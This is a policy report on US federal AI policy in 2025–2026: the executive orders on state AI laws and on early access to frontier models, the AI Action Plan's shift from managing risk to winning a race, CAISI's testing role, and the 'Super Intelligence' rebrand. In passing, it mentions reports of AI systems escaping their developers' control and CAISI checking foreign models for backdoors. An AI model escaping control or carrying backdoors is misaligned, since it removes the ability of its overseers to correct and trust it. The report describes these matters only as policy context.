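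Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, the same day OMB issued its guidance on language models. The Federal Register published the order five days later. The order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of state AI laws it considered onerous and to set terms under which states with such laws would lose part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies had to work out whether they could attach similar conditions to their grants. Under the Plan, the FCC only had to carry out an evaluation, but the order required it to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

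The order also went beyond the Plan. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so each of these measures depends on powers that the president does not fully control. The task force has to persuade judges. The FCC would need to show that Congress has given it authority over AI models, which are not obviously a communications service. Agencies can add conditions to grants only where the law allows, and states can challenge conditions they think go too far. The threat of losing money may still influence state legislators before any court rules.

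Congress has the clearest power to override state laws, and the order directed the president's AI and science advisers to draft recommendations for a statute. They were not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most of those on data centre infrastructure, or rules for how state governments buy and use AI. These exceptions are the closest the order comes to the Plan's support for "prudent" state laws.

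The White House released its legislative framework in March 2026, asking Congress to override state AI laws that unduly burden developers while leaving states their general powers to protect children and consumers. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026, so state AI laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or the states change them.

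## From managing risk to winning a race

In 2025 the White House began describing the aim of its AI policy as winning a race rather than managing risk, though the policy itself changed less than the description. The Action Plan dropped discrimination as a concern, kept a good deal of safety work that matters to national security, and added concerns about political bias and Chinese AI. In June 2026 the administration went further and asked developers to give the government early access to their most capable models.

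### The wording on AI.gov

The Biden-era site stated its purpose at the foot of the page. In the January 2025 copy of the NAIAC page, the administration promises that the United States will lead in "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation" and benefit from AI "while mitigating its risks". The opening statement of the new home page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, says that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and does not mention risk. The reason it gives for the race is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits.

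The old site's menu had nine entries, including pages for commenting on draft policies and looking up the AI systems that agencies used. The new menu has four: the home page, the Plan, education and the student competition. The old site also published an outside committee's advice, whereas the orders and fact sheets on the new one come from the White House. These differences are weaker evidence of a change in policy than the statements of purpose, because a site that promotes a single document needs fewer pages. For example, agencies still have to compile inventories of their AI systems, although AI.gov no longer has a page for those inventories.

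American leadership in AI was already an aim before 2025. Trump's 2019 order was titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", the Biden-era statement also included a promise to lead, and NAIAC had a working group whose remit included competitiveness. But in the Biden-era wording, safety was part of what the country would lead in, while the new wording describes AI as a contest that one country wins by having the largest industry.

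The Plan argues for deregulation more directly than the home page does. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It recommends that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back, and that OMB work with agencies to revise or repeal rules that do so unnecessarily. Yet it criticizes Executive Order 14110 only for having "foreshadowed" an onerous regime. That wording is accurate, because the order had imposed few duties on developers and left little federal regulation of them to remove.

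### The safety work the Plan kept

The Plan states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes models hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence, where lives may depend on them. The Plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control (keeping a system within the limits people set) and robustness against deliberate attacks. Agencies would also hold a hackathon, which CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes as a way to crowdsource the search for vulnerabilities.

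A second set of recommendations would build what the Plan calls an "evaluations ecosystem". NIST would publish guidelines for agencies to test AI systems for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would fund sites for testing new systems in realistic conditions. The Plan also says that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, one of its few hints of a larger role for them.

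Much of this work involves CAISI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Seventeen of the Plan's recommendations name it, counting one that appears twice. CAISI would lead testing of frontier models for potential use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Plan argues that because American models are ahead, any dangerous capabilities they have are likely to be available to foreign adversaries soon afterwards. CAISI would also check foreign AI systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to access a system or change its behavior.

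Under the Plan, CAISI would test models "in partnership with" developers, so it would depend on their cooperation. The Plan does not propose giving CAISI the power to demand a model or stop its release.

The Plan also prepares for failures in AI systems. It recommends that NIST help add AI to the standards and tools that incident response teams use. Federal cybersecurity playbooks would require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats.

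The Plan's firmest safety recommendation is on biosecurity. Some companies make genetic material to order, and a malicious customer could use them to help build a dangerous pathogen. The Plan would require every institution that receives federal research funding to use suppliers that screen genetic sequences and customers. It also recommends a means of enforcing this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Most of its other safety recommendations are for research, guidance or cooperation.

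### The risks that dropped out and those that took their place

NAIAC argued in 2024 that AI safety covers both discrimination by simple automated systems and the risk of AI helping people build weapons. The Plan addresses the weapons risk, but none of its recommendations mentions discrimination or civil rights. It also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

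Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance* says that NIST developed that framework through several public drafts and workshops before releasing it in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, so editing it would not remove any legal duty. Edits could still affect which harms organisations look for when they follow it.

The Plan uses the word "bias" in a different sense from the Biden-era documents, where it mostly referred to systems that treat some groups of people unfairly. Congress had told NAIAC's policing subcommittee to advise on bias alongside civil rights and disability rights. The Plan addresses "top-down ideological bias" in a model's answers by recommending that the government not buy such models. It similarly asks CAISI to study whether Chinese models censor their answers or repeat Communist Party talking points.

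The administration stopped presenting discrimination as one of the main problems of AI policy, but agencies still have to deal with it in their own systems. OMB's testing requirements for "high-impact AI" cover civil rights, and anti-discrimination statutes remain in force.

### Reactions to the Plan

The administration argues that private companies will win the race if the government lets them. The Plan's signed introduction, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, calls the race "America's to win". According to the Plan, the main thing holding AI back is slow adoption by large organisations, caused partly by complex regulation and distrust. It also warns that if the United States does not meet foreign demand for AI, other countries will turn to its rivals. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the free-market R Street Institute, similarly presents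 the Plan as a roadmap for innovation led by the private sector.

Labour, consumer and other advocacy groups responded in July 2025 with a "People's AI Action Plan". They objected to technology and oil companies shaping the rules for AI at the expense of workers and families. The administration could point to the more than 10,000 public comments it took and to the Plan's "worker-first" agenda, though that agenda is mostly training and research and gives workers no new say over how employers use AI. The large technology companies got some but not all of what they asked for in their comments, which only partly supports the critics.

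Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours more oversight of AI, was more positive. Its *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* argues that many of the provisions reflect an emerging consensus between the parties, and praises those that increase oversight. The group's two main worries were that withholding money from states with "onerous" AI rules could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy, and that buying only "objective" models could alienate Democrats concerned about misinformation and bias. The Plan addressed the first worry by supporting "prudent" state laws, but that support counted for much less after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI rules.

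Some readers concerned mainly with the dangers of advanced AI welcomed the Plan's security provisions. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, approved of the attention to weapons risks, the interpretability research and CAISI's work on standards. It argued that both parties should want the government to have the staff, expertise and legal powers to guard against such risks. The AI company Anthropic praised the Plan for prioritising research on interpretability, control and robustness, according to Blockchain News' *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Bolster US Leadership*.

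These readers and the advocacy groups were largely judging different parts of the Plan, so both could be right. Those who welcomed the Plan faced a harder question about whether the government would pay for the safety work. By late 2026 CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Early access to models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that the White House had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it.

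Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about protecting computer networks. It gave several agencies 30 days to strengthen cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It also gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

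Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. These partners get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may have to wait longer.

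Biden's order required developers to report safety test results. Under Trump's order, the government asks for access to the model itself, which is more valuable, but companies can refuse. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

The order is also narrower than the Plan in one respect. Only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is covered, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. It does not name CAISI, which the Plan had put in charge of testing frontier models. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST.

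Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* describes the order as "a modest shift" from a largely deregulatory approach. That seems a better description than the one in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. That claim overlooks the testing agreements the Commerce Department had announced in May. But the law firm is right that the order creates substantial government machinery for a voluntary scheme.

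The administration presented the order as consistent with its earlier AI policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists it after the repeal of Biden's policies, the Action Plan and the order on state laws, as part of one record. In the order, the administration promises to strengthen "our global AI dominance". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order connects network security with keeping the country's lead in AI.

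The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, when an official confirmed that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. Some secrecy is understandable when the tests are classified, but without the framework, outsiders cannot check what companies have agreed to do.

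### "Super Intelligence" and the industry accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, on their websites and in their reports and correspondence. The order does not apply to the wording of statutes. Its stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. Trump later described people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

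AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that is better than the best human minds at almost everything. The order instead defines Super Intelligence as everything the existing statutory definition of AI covers, including any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

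The order makes some safety debates harder to follow. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. As researchers use the word, that would ban a kind of system that may not exist yet, but under the order's definition it would ban all AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep the older term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would too. Federal agencies have mostly complied with the order, though Giella found both terms in use at the Departments of State and Energy.

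*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, after a White House summit. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. The vice president used the occasion to say the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

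The accord followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, and Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord was a response to risk, but it left the companies to manage that risk themselves. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises. The Biden administration had also relied on voluntary commitments, but it combined them with compulsory reporting.

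### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the news site The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that the commerce secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

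The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

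The centre was already struggling. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. If it does not start publishing them again, outsiders will have little chance of noticing any political interference. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to a new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that Trump had requested from his council of science advisers.

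AI.gov's wording hardly changed in this period. By October 2026 the White House had added the June order and its fact sheet to the home page, but the opening statement was still about a race for global dominance. The list of executive orders omitted the September order, and the page's headings still used "AI". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the fact sheet announcing the new term, appeared under a menu with links to "AI.Gov" and "Lead the World in AI".
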